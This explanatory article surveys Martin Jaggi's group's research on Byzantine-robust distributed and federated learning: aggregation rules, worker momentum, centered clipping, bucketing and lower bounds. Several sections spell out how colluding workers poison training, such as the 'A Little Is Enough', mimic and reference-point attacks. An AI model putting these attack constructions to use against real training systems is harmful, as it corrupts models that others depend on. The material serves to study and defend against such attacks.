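# Martin Jaggi's research on Byzantine-robust distributed learning

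## Training a shared model when some workers cannot be trusted

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the area of machine learning that studies how to train one model on many computers when some of them send wrong or malicious results. Martin Jaggi, a computer scientist at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began publishing a series of papers on the problem in 2020 with Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and Lie He, who were then doctoral students in his laboratory. They proposed ways to combine the computers' results that limit the harm a dishonest minority can do, and proved how much it can still cause.

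The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In computing, it describes a machine that may behave in any way. The cause may be malice, but *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also lists software bugs, network delays and biases in local data. The problem is most serious in federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates. A company can't inspect a stranger's phone as it could a machine in its own data centre, and federated learning is designed so that the company doesn't need to see the data on that phone either.

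### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. A server holds the current list and, at the start of each round, sends it to the workers, the computers or organisations taking part. Each worker draws a small random sample of its data and computes a gradient, a vector that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that sample. (Strictly, the gradient points the way the error grows, and the server steps the opposite way.) The workers return their gradients, and the server updates the parameters:

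$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

Here $x_t$ is the parameter list in round $t$, $V_i$ is the vector from worker $i$, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $F$ is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns $n$ vectors into one. Ordinary training uses the average for $F$ because each gradient has a random error from its sample, and averaging $n$ independent gradients divides the variance of that error by $n$.

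Suppose five workers are training a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. But an attacker who controls the fifth worker can make the average −10. The honest values add up to 4.0, so the fifth worker sends −54, and (4.0 − 54)/5 = −10. The same subtraction works for any target and for vectors of any length. In *Brief Announcement*, a short account of the same research, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it works against every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so giving some workers smaller weights does not prevent the attack.

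A false value can do harm even when it is harder to spot than a −54 among ones. If the fifth worker sends −1, the average falls to 0.6, and the server takes a step 40% too short. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that moderate false values from a small number of machines can considerably reduce a model's performance.

The classical remedy for faulty machines is replication, in which several machines do the same job and the majority's answer is accepted. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this suits machine learning poorly. If all the workers process the same data, each repeats the heavy computation, and distributing it gains nothing. If they only vote on an update that one of them proposes, they cannot tell whether the proposer computed it from real data. Researchers therefore looked for a rule $F$ that stays close to the average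 of the honest workers' inputs, whatever the few other inputs are.

### What the Byzantine workers may do

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) assumes that at least $(1-\delta)n$ of the $n$ workers are honest, meaning that they follow the procedure. The rest, called Byzantine workers, may send the server anything. They know everything the honest workers compute and may collude, but they cannot control the server or tamper with the honest workers. Few real attackers know this much, but the paper assumes they do because a defence that works against such attackers also works against those who know less.

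The Byzantine workers must be a minority, and even then no rule can always recover the honest average. For example, with ten workers, at most two of them Byzantine, eight might send 0 and two might send 1. The honest average is 0 if the ones are false, but 2/8 = 0.25 if two of the zeros are false. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit. With $f$ Byzantine workers out of $n$, the worst-case squared error of any rule is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest vectors. This bound is a third of the variance for two Byzantine workers in ten, and twice the variance for four in ten.

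The set of Byzantine workers also stays the same throughout training. The three researchers' earlier preprint, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020), let the set vary from round to round, as the work on Krum had done. In the 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if different workers can turn Byzantine in each round, no method can guarantee reaching the best parameters, because a worker's past behavior then gives no information about its present behavior. They acknowledged that one attacker might pose as many workers or take over another worker's name, and suggested registering all participants beforehand. Registration is reasonable for a consortium of hospitals but much harder for a project that anyone on the internet may join.

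The defender wants an accurate model. In the theorems, this means that training should reach parameters $x$ where $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \le \epsilon$, so the error $f$ is nearly flat and small changes to $x$ barely reduce it. The experiments measure accuracy on test data.

A robust rule does not provide privacy, which means keeping the server or the other workers from learning about a participant's data. A model can also be as accurate as the theorems guarantee and still contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study and leave them as an open problem.

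### Krum, medians and trimmed means

One natural fix is for the server to pick the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. Suppose five honest workers send 1, while two colluding workers send 601 and 101. The sum is 600² + 100² = 370,000 for an honest vector and 5 × 100² + 500² = 300,000 for the vector 101, so the server picks 101. Theworker that sent 601 gives up the chance of having its own vector picked in order to move the average towards its accomplice's.

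Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, closes this hole by ignoring distant vectors. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine empire.) For each vector $V_i$ the server finds the $n-f-2$ closest others and adds up the squared distances to those alone:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is among those closest vectors. The server then uses the vector with the lowest score. In the example $n-f-2$ is 3. Each honest vector has three identical neighbours and scores 0, while 101 scores 30,000. The vector at 601 no longer counts for anything.

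Blanchard and colleagues proved that if $2f+2<n$ and the workers' random error is small enough relative to the true gradient, Krum's output points on average in roughly the right direction, and training approaches a region where the gradient is small. The guarantee doesn't hold inside that region, where the gradient is smaller than a certain multiple of the random error. That multiple grows with the number of workers. Even when every worker is honest, Krum uses one worker's vector and discards the rest, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. Practitioners have tended to prefer a variant called MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors, although nobody proved it robust until Bareilles and colleagues did so in 2026.

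Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the first entries of all the vectors, then of the second entries, and so on:

$$[\mathrm{CM}(V_1,\dots,V_n)]_j = \mathrm{median}([V_1]_j,\dots,[V_n]_j)$$

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. In the earlier example, where five workers sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −54, the median is 1.0. Trimming one value from each end removes −54 and 1.1 and leaves an average of about 0.97. The honest value of 1.1 is lost because the rule always trims both ends, wherever the attackers' values fall.

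Surviving an attack is not enough, as Yin and colleagues point out: a server that always answers zero is perfectly immune and perfectly useless. They therefore asked how accurate a robust method could be. If each of $n$ workers holds $k$ data points drawn from the same source, then for strongly convex problems (bowl-shaped ones, with a single lowest point) no method can bring the error in the parameters below the order of

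$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. Without Byzantine workers the δ disappears, and the error keeps falling as workers join. With them it levels off at about $\delta/\sqrt{k}$, however many workers take part, so long as the Byzantine share stays the same. The trimmed mean reaches this limit on such problems, and so does the median when each worker has enough data.

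The geometric median treats the vectors whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v - V_i\|$$

With squared distances this formula would give the plain average. Without the square, faraway points have less influence, and the result stays bounded as long as the false vectors make up less than half of the total weight. Jaggi and the two students call this rule RFA, after the algorithm in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019). Pillutla and colleagues combined the workers' model parameters, whereas the EPFL papers combine gradients. Their server used a cryptographic protocol that reveals only averages of the updates, and they computed an approximate geometric median from a few such averages, which took three times the usual communication. They excluded the full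 Byzantine setting by assuming that workers could submit false updates but had to follow the protocol. If workers can also violate the protocol, no rule built from such averages is Byzantine-robust. Privacy and robustness conflict here because most robust rules require the individual vectors that a private protocol hides.

### Noise within a worker and differences between workers

All of these rules assume that honest vectors lie close together and false ones lie far from them. But honest vectors can differ for two reasons, and Jaggi, Karimireddy and He's two main papers each address one.

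One reason is chance. A worker estimates its gradient from a small random sample, so a worker whose true gradient is 1 may send 0.7 in one round and 1.2 in the next. The gradient noise σ² bounds the variance of these estimates. The other reason is that workers hold different data. A phone whose owner writes in Finnish and a phone whose owner writes in Portuguese would pull a text-prediction model in different directions even if each computed its gradient from everything its owner had ever typed. The heterogeneity ζ² bounds this disagreement. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, state the two bounds side by side:

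$$\mathbb{E}\|g_i(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_j\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient that worker $i$ estimates from its sample, $f_i$ is the model's error on all of worker $i$'s data, and $f$ is the average of the $f_i$ over the honest workers.

Using more data per round reduces noise but not heterogeneity. A worker that uses a hundred data points per round instead of one cuts the variance of its gradient estimate a hundredfold. But if one worker's true gradient is 3 and another's is −1, larger samples only bring each worker's estimate closer to its own true gradient. This makes defence harder, because an honest worker with unusual data looks much like an attacker. A rule that discards outliers may discard the only worker with Finnish text.

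The 2021 paper sets ζ² to zero, which means that every honest worker's gradient is, on average, the gradient of the same function. This suits a data centre that distributes shuffled data among its own machines. The 2020 preprint addresses workers with different data, as is usual in federated learning.

### The researchers and the order of the papers

Jaggi heads EPFL's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory and was a tenure-track assistant professor when these papers appeared. EPFL later announced Jaggi's promotion to associate professor. Jaggi supervised both students' theses, *Optimization methods for collaborative learning* (Karimireddy, 2021) and *Distributed Optimization with Byzantine Robustness Guarantees* (He, 2023).

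The preprint on heterogeneous data came first, in June 2020, with Karimireddy and He as equal contributors. It proposed averaging small random groups of the workers' vectors before applying a rule such as Krum. The authors called this "resampling" and later developed it into bucketing. In December 2020, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi posted the paper that appeared at ICML in 2021. It introduced a new aggregation rule, centered clipping, and used worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. Karimireddy had moved to Berkeley by the time of the 2022 paper on training without a server.

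Much of the field they entered had begun in another EPFL laboratory, the Distributed Computing Laboratory of Rachid Guerraoui, a co-author of the Krum papers. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another co-author, wrote a thesis there, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020). It presents Krum along with Bulyan, a method for strengthening other rules in high dimensions, and Kardam, a filter for workers that do not keep to a common clock. The two laboratories worked separately but knew each other's research well. Jaggi was an examiner of El Mhamdi's thesis, and Guerraoui was an examiner of He's. ByzFL, a software library from Guerraoui's laboratory, now offers centered clipping and bucketing alongside Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

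## The 2021 paper: centered clipping and momentum

The older rules all look for a point in the middle of the workers' vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues opened their 2021 paper by proving that this approach can fail in two ways. Median-like rules can miss the best parameters even when every worker is honest, and attackers can permanently keep a method from reaching those parameters if it does not track which worker sent which vector.

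### Failure without an attacker

Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, and the average gets closer to 0 as more workers join. But the median of an odd number of values is always one of those values, so here it is always +1 or −1. Krum also returns one of the vectors it receives. With either rule, the server takes a full-sized step in a random direction when it should not move, however many workers there are.

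Lopsided noise causes a steady bias instead. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values from 1 upwards with density $3/x^4$. Their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, so a server that uses the median underestimates the gradient by 16% in every round, however many workers it has.

They also produced the failure in real training, on an altered version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each digit was half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up about 75% of the images. Sixteen honest workers held shuffled data and computed each gradient from a single image. In most rounds, the majority of gradients came from the two common digits and resembled each other. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum followed that majority, so models trained with them never learned the other eight digits, and their accuracy stopped near 75%. Training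 with the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

This is a harsh test, since few people train on one image at a time with classes this uneven. With large batches, the noise in image tasks is close to a bell curve, where the mean and median are equal. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-like rules may be good enough in that case.

### Why the server has to remember

The other failure requires an attack sustained over many rounds. In a time-coupled attack, Byzantine workers send vectors that differ from the honest average by less than the honest workers' own noise. No single round looks suspicious, but the errors all push the same way and add up. Other researchers had published two such attacks in 2019 and 2020, "A Little Is Enough" and "inner-product manipulation", and had used them to defeat the leading aggregation rules. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura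 and colleagues (2022) showed how much "A Little Is Enough" depends on pushing the same way each round. When they made it reverse direction every round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

A small example shows why memory matters. Suppose that in each round, about ten of a hundred workers send 1 and the rest send 0. All of them may be honest, each with a 10% chance of sending 1, in which case the true gradient is 0.1. Or ten attackers may be sending 1 every time, in which case the true gradient is 0. A server that looks only at the numbers, and not at who sent them, can't tell these cases apart even after a thousand rounds. A server that keeps a tally for each worker can, because after a hundred rounds either every worker has sent about ten ones or ten workers have sent a hundred each.

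Karimireddy and colleagues turned this weakness into a theorem. It covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. For any such method there is a training problem on which the error after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^\star) \ge \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $x^\star$ is the best parameter list, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the one the method returns, and Ω means "at least a constant times". The number μ measures strong convexity, or how sharply the bowl-shaped error function curves upwards. The example above gives the same formula. The two possible gradients differ by $G = 0.1$, and $G^2 = 0.01$ is roughly $\delta\sigma^2 = 0.1 \times 0.09$. In a bowl with curvature μ, a gradient error of $G$ moves the apparent bottom by $G/\mu$ and costs $G^2/2\mu$ in accuracy of fit. The flatter the bowl,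 the greater the damage, and more rounds do nothing to reduce it.

Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all fall under this theorem.

### Centered clipping

The new aggregation rule deals with the first of these problems, the distortion of honest noise. It starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and limits how far each worker can pull the result away from it:

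$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector from worker $i$ and τ is the clipping radius. If a vector is within τ of the reference, the server leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the server shortens the vector's difference from the reference to length τ, keeping the direction of that difference.

If nine honest values average 1 and lie within 0.5 of it, and one attacker sends 100, the plain average is (9 + 100)/10 = 10.9. Centered clipping with a reference of 1 and a radius of 0.5 leaves the honest values unchanged, and their differences from the reference sum to zero. It shrinks the attacker's difference from 99 to 0.5, so the result is 1 + 0.5/10 = 1.05. The result would be the same if the attacker sent a million. Centered clipping also discards no values, so an honest gradient from a rare digit still has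 some influence.

The example assumes a reference close to the honest values. If the reference were 3, the server would clip all nine honest values as well, and the result would be 3 + (−4.5 + 0.5)/10 = 2.6. The server can repeat the step with 2.6 as the new reference, moving 0.4 closer to the honest values each time until they come within the clipping radius.

To say how good such a rule is, Karimireddy and colleagues define a robust aggregator as one whose output $\hat{x}$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$. In this definition $\bar{x}$ is the honest average, $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and $c$ is a constant. They show that no rule can beat the order of $\delta\rho^2$. For centered clipping they prove that, if δ is at most 0.1, then after $l$ passes from a starting point $v_0$

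$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar{x}\|^2 \le 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar{x}\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

The effect of a bad starting point shrinks with each pass, but only if 9.7δ is below 1. The constant 4000 makes the guarantee weak. With 10% Byzantine workers, the last term is $400\rho^2$, which allows the output to be twenty times as far from the honest average as two honest vectors typically are from each other. The authors say that they did not try to optimise the constants and that there is room for improvement.

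The theorem about memory still applies to centered clipping without momentum, because the method carries the last aggregate forward but does not track which worker sent which gradient. In this form, it too lost considerable accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

### Worker momentum

The missing memory sits with the workers. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each honest worker sends a running average of all its gradients so far:

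$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_i(x_{t-1}) + \beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

With β = 0.9 the latest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. Suppose that the true gradient stays constant and that a worker's noise is independent from round to round, with variance σ². After many rounds the variance of the running average is

$$0.1^2\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{0.01}{0.19}\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.053\,\sigma^2$$

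so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of what it was. A constant bias does not shrink at all, because the weights add up to 1.

Momentum makes it harder for attackers to hide among the honest workers. Under Özfatura and colleagues' formula for the "A Little Is Enough" attack, five attackers among 25 workers place their vectors about 0.25 standard deviations from the honest mean in each coordinate. If the noise is normally distributed, about 80% of honest values lie farther from the mean than that. Momentum narrows the honest spread, so the same offset becomes 1.1 standard deviations with β = 0.9 and about 3.5 with β = 0.99. The attackers can reduce their offset to fit the narrower spread, but then they do less harm.

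El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) had already proposed the same defence, applying momentum at the workers, in the preprint *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*. Practitioners usually apply momentum at the server, after aggregation. The two are equivalent with plain averaging but not with a robust rule, because the aggregates are already biased when the server averages them over time. El-Mhamdi et al. proved that momentum at the workers lowers the variance of honest vectors relative to their length, provided that successive gradients point in similar enough directions. In 440 training runs with Krum, the median and Bulyan, the accuracy lost to attacks was up to eleven times smaller with momentum at the workers than at the server.

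They also checked whether the conditions behind the older rules' guarantees held during training. Fewer than 2% of the attacked runs met those conditions for even a single step, so the older theorems, though correct, rarely applied.

Karimireddy and colleagues added the proof that training converges. Let $A_T$ be the expected squared gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds. For worker momentum with any robust aggregator, and leaving constants aside,

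$$A_T \lesssim \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1/n+\delta}{T}}$$

This average is small once training has nearly settled. On the right, $1/n$ reflects the noise that remains after averaging over the workers, and δ reflects the effect of the Byzantine workers. With 100 honest workers, the sum $1/n+\delta$ is 0.01. If ten of the hundred are Byzantine, it is 0.11, and training needs about eleven times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Doubling the number of workers would halve the 0.01 but only reduce the 0.11 to 0.105. The whole expression still goes to zero as training continues, unlike the error of a memoryless method. For longer planned runs, the proof requires β closer to 1 and smaller steps, which keep the running averages from lagging too far behind the changing gradient.

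### Tests beyond the proof

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers and shuffled data. In most tests, five workers were Byzantine. They used the "A Little Is Enough" attack, flipped bits in their messages or trained on false labels. For inner-product manipulation, which sends a scaled-down reversal of the honest average, Karimireddy and colleagues used eleven Byzantine workers to make the attack stronger. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule. Centered clipping did best in almost all the tests, and against the two time-coupled attacks it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

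These tests had 20% and 44% Byzantine workers, but the proof for centered clipping covers at most 10%. The good results are therefore evidence only that the method works against the four attacks tested, all designed before it existed.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, closed part of this gap, though not for centered clipping. They proved that worker momentum converges with six older rules, including the trimmed mean, both medians and a variant of Krum, whenever fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. This works because the honest workers' running averages draw closer together during training, which shrinks the difference between the median and the mean. Momentum therefore largely fixes the first failure as well as the second. When attackers are few, the bound for the trimmed mean improves as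 workers join, but the bounds for the medians and the Krum variant, which don't average, get worse.

Farhadkhani and colleagues, who worked in Guerraoui's laboratory, criticized centered clipping because choosing the radius requires knowing the noise level in advance and the proof needs a starting guess with a known maximum error. In their tests, β = 0.99 protected the rule against "A Little Is Enough" but badly lowered its accuracy when attackers used false labels. The rule could do well with β = 0.9. Their results suggest that the 2021 defence depends more on momentum than on the clipping rule.

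### An attack on the reference point

Centered clipping is vulnerable because its reference point is the previous aggregate, which a worker who knows the step size can compute from two successive versions of the model. Özfatura and colleagues observed that earlier attacks aimed at the current honest average, so their vectors often lay far enough from the reference for the server to clip them. Attackers can avoid clipping by aiming near the reference instead. The rule also ignores direction, so it treats two vectors at the same distance from the reference the same way, even if one helps training and the other harms it.

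They used these observations to design an attack and tested it with five Byzantine workers among 25. With β = 0.99 and shuffled data, the attack reduced the accuracy of centered clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, accuracy fell by 5 to 7%. The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

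This is consistent with the 2021 theorem, whose proof covers only up to 10% attackers rather than 20%. But it weakens the experimental evidence that the method was safe against a much larger share of attackers than the proof covers.

As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues proposed making the reference harder to predict. The server divides the workers into partly random groups and clips one group after another, using each group's result as the reference for the next. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the level without attackers. But the first group is still clipped against the old, predictable reference, and they acknowledge that protection weakens when several attackers land in the same group. They tested the remedy against existing attacks and their own, but not against one designed to defeat it.

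### When identities change

Karimireddy and colleagues assumed a fixed set of Byzantine workers and suggested registration, because a worker's history is useful only if the worker stays the same. They gave an impossibility result for the case where the set changes in every round, but left open how much change a method can tolerate.

In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) constructed an attack that can defeat worker momentum by changing which workers are Byzantine in only about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds, or 100 rounds out of 10,000. A worker that was Byzantine for a while, because of a temporary fault or poisoned data, still has the false gradients in its running average after it recovers. If the fault moves from worker to worker, it can bias all the running averages at once, leaving the server without a clean majority to rely on.

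In their MNIST experiment, eight of 17 workers were Byzantine and reversed the signs of their gradients, and the researchers picked a new set of eight at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while momentum with β = 0.9 still performed well when it changed every 20. These results are consistent with momentum averaging over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and ten for β = 0.9. A larger β thus makes it easier to expose workers whose attack builds up over many rounds, but it also makes training more vulnerable when the set of Byzantine workers changes.

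Dorfman and colleagues proposed a method with a much shorter memory. Workers occasionally compute many gradients within one round, and the server uses these larger samples to correct the bias in its aggregate. The method tolerates about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds in which the Byzantine workers change, with almost no loss of speed, but its proof assumes that gradient noise never exceeds a fixed limit, whereas the 2021 paper assumes only that the noise has bounded variance. In a CIFAR-10 test with few Byzantine workers at any one time, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than the new method.

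### When only some workers take part

Even with fixed identities, the workers present in a given round may not be a fair sample. Federated learning with phones usually involves only a small share of the participants at a time. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine and each worker joins a round with 10% probability. The Byzantine workers then outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) point out how such risks accumulate. If each round is unsafe with probability $P$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe round in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$. When $P$ is about 7%, this chance reaches about 98% within fifty rounds. Attackers can raise the risk further by appearing only when few others do. Maric and Abbas stress that an unsafe round removes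 the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model, and they suggest that the server wait until enough workers have reported.

Malinovskii (2026) proves in the doctoral thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that clipping the differences between successive gradients can protect training even if attackers hold a majority in some rounds. An honest gradient can change only slightly when the parameters move slightly, so the server has reason to limit larger changes. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) object in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that this approach needs very large samples or full gradients, which require too much computation for deep learning.

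Their alternative extends the idea of worker momentum. The server stores the last running average from every worker, scales down the ones that are out of date, and applies the robust rule to all of them, including those from workers absent that round. If 20% of all workers are attackers, they then supply 20% of the vectors in every round. On CIFAR-10, with 25 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, and 10% participation, two standard training methods collapsed in the first pass through the data even with centered clipping. The method with stored averages remained stable and usually reached the highest accuracy, but it did poorly with some other aggregation rules.

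The proof again covers much less than the experiments. In a simplified case that Otsuka and colleagues work out, with $c = 10$ and 10% participation, it holds only if fewer than one in 540 workers is Byzantine. They have not yet tested an attack designed to exploit the stored averages.

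## Bucketing: robust training when workers hold different data

Worker momentum works because the random errors in an honest worker's gradients cancel out over time, but differences between workers' data do not. If one hospital's true gradient is 3 and another's is −1, their running averages settle near 3 and −1 no matter how many rounds they cover, and an attacker can send any value in between without standing out.

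When workers hold different data, an update quite unlike the rest may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from an honest worker with rare data and be among the most valuable the server receives. The server cannot tell which from the update alone. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) address this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the revised version of their preprint on resampling.

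Larger batches don't help when workers hold different data, although they would have fixed the failure on shuffled digits in the 2021 paper. A worker that has only images of sevens sends a gradient for sevens whether it uses one image or a thousand.

The older rules therefore fail on such data even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues used an uneven version of MNIST like the one in the 2021 paper, but sorted it by digit before dividing it among the workers, so most held a single digit. Plain averaging still reached almost 99% accuracy. Krum and the two medians lost 9 to 18 points because they learned only the two or three most common digits. No single worker's vector represented the whole, as in the earlier example of workers that send +1 or −1.

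Attackers can produce the same imbalance on purpose. In the mimic attack, all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker, so that its data count too much. If five of 25 workers do this, the server receives six identical vectors, and even a plain average gives the copied worker 24% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would have among the 20 honest workers alone. The attackers watch the honest vectors for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which these vary most, and copy the worker whose vector lies farthest along it. Even if the server noticed the identical vectors, it couldn't tell which was the original, and the attackers could hide the copying by adding a little noise.

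On evenly distributed digits, this attack cut Krum's accuracy to 37%. A server with no defence at all stayed at about 93%.

### Averaging in small random groups

Bucketing is a step that the server performs before it applies an existing rule. In each round, the server shuffles the $n$ vectors it has received and cuts the shuffled list into buckets of $s$ vectors each, with a smaller one at the end if $n$ doesn't divide evenly. It averages the vectors in each bucket:

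$$y_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k \in \text{bucket } i} x_k$$

Bucketing then gives these averages to Krum, a median or another rule, as if each came from one worker. The earlier resampling method copied every vector $s$ times and formed $n$ groups. Training converged about equally fast with both, but bucketing gives the rule fewer vectors to process.

Suppose four honest workers send 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the server pairs them at random. Two of the three possible pairings match each 1 with a −1, so both buckets average 0, which is the true mean. The third pairs equal values, so the buckets average 1 and −1. Over all three pairings, bucketing halves the mean squared distance between two vectors, from 8/3 to 4/3. In general, buckets of size $s$ divide the honest variance by $s$. The shuffle also prevents any honest worker from remaining an outlier, and so being left out of the result, round after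 round.

Buckets of size $s$ divide the variance of the honest vectors by $s$, but they can also multiply the Byzantine share by $s$, because one Byzantine vector contaminates its whole bucket. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two make 12 pairs and one single vector. At most five of these 13 buckets (38%) are contaminated, so most buckets remain honest. Buckets of three make nine buckets, of which up to five (56%) can be contaminated. The honest majority is lost when the five Byzantine workers land in five different buckets, which happens in about 36% of rounds with a fair shuffle.

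Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the exchange is worthwhile if $s \le \delta_{\max}/\delta$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest Byzantine share that the underlying rule can handle. In their analysis, $\delta_{\max}$ is just under a quarter for Krum and just under a half for the two medians. With the largest $s$ allowed, all three rules become robust aggregators with an error of order $\delta\rho^2$, although for the coordinate-wise median the constant grows with the number of parameters. At 20% Byzantine workers, the theorem allows buckets of two for the medians but no bucketing for Krum.

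They repeated both MNIST tests with $s = 2$ and without momentum. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when workers hold different digits.

| Aggregation rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
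| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing brings the geometric median close to the plain average in both tests. Krum still does poorly under the mimic attack, which is consistent with the theorem because the test lies outside the range the theorem covers for Krum. Centered clipping does well without bucketing, probably because it shortens outlying vectors instead of discarding them.

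The plain average scores best under the mimic attack, so this attack mainly harms servers that use a defense. Servers still need one, because a single worker can steer a plain average anywhere. But the result means that robustness has a downside, which mostly affects workers with unusual data.

The researchers also tested reversed gradients, false labels, "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. Bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack. Momentum alone was not enough against the last two. A separate test recorded whose vector Krum selected when a few of 20 workers trained on false labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a Byzantine worker, probably because the Byzantine workers could draw on the whole dataset, so their vectors were more alike than the honest workers' were. Larger buckets spread Krum's choices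 more evenly over the honest workers.

### An error that no algorithm can remove

Bucketing reduces the harm from different data, but Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some of it must remain. For any algorithm there is a training problem on which the final parameters $\hat{x}$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), a group at EPFL that included Guerraoui, give a short version of the proof in *Fixing by Mixing*. It compares two situations that look the same to the server. The earlier example of ten workers, at most two of them Byzantine, becomes a training problem with one parameter $x$ if the error is $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ for eight workers and $\frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ for the other two. As before, the right answer is 0 if the two are lying, and 0.25 if they are honest and two of the eight are lying. The safest choice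 is halfway between, at 0.125, and it leaves a squared gradient of about 0.0156 in both cases. In the second case ζ² is 0.1875, so the unavoidable error is a twelfth of ζ². With $f$ Byzantine workers out of $n$, the same argument gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,\zeta^2$$

The malicious workers in this example can follow the procedure exactly, computing every gradient correctly from made-up data. Tracking each worker's history, which solved the problem of time-coupled attacks, does not help here because their histories are consistent. More rounds or larger batches do not help either.

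The method of Karimireddy and colleagues comes as close to this limit as any method can, apart from constants. With worker momentum and a robust aggregator, the expected squared gradient averaged over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$c\,\delta\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{c\,\delta + 1/n}{T}}$$

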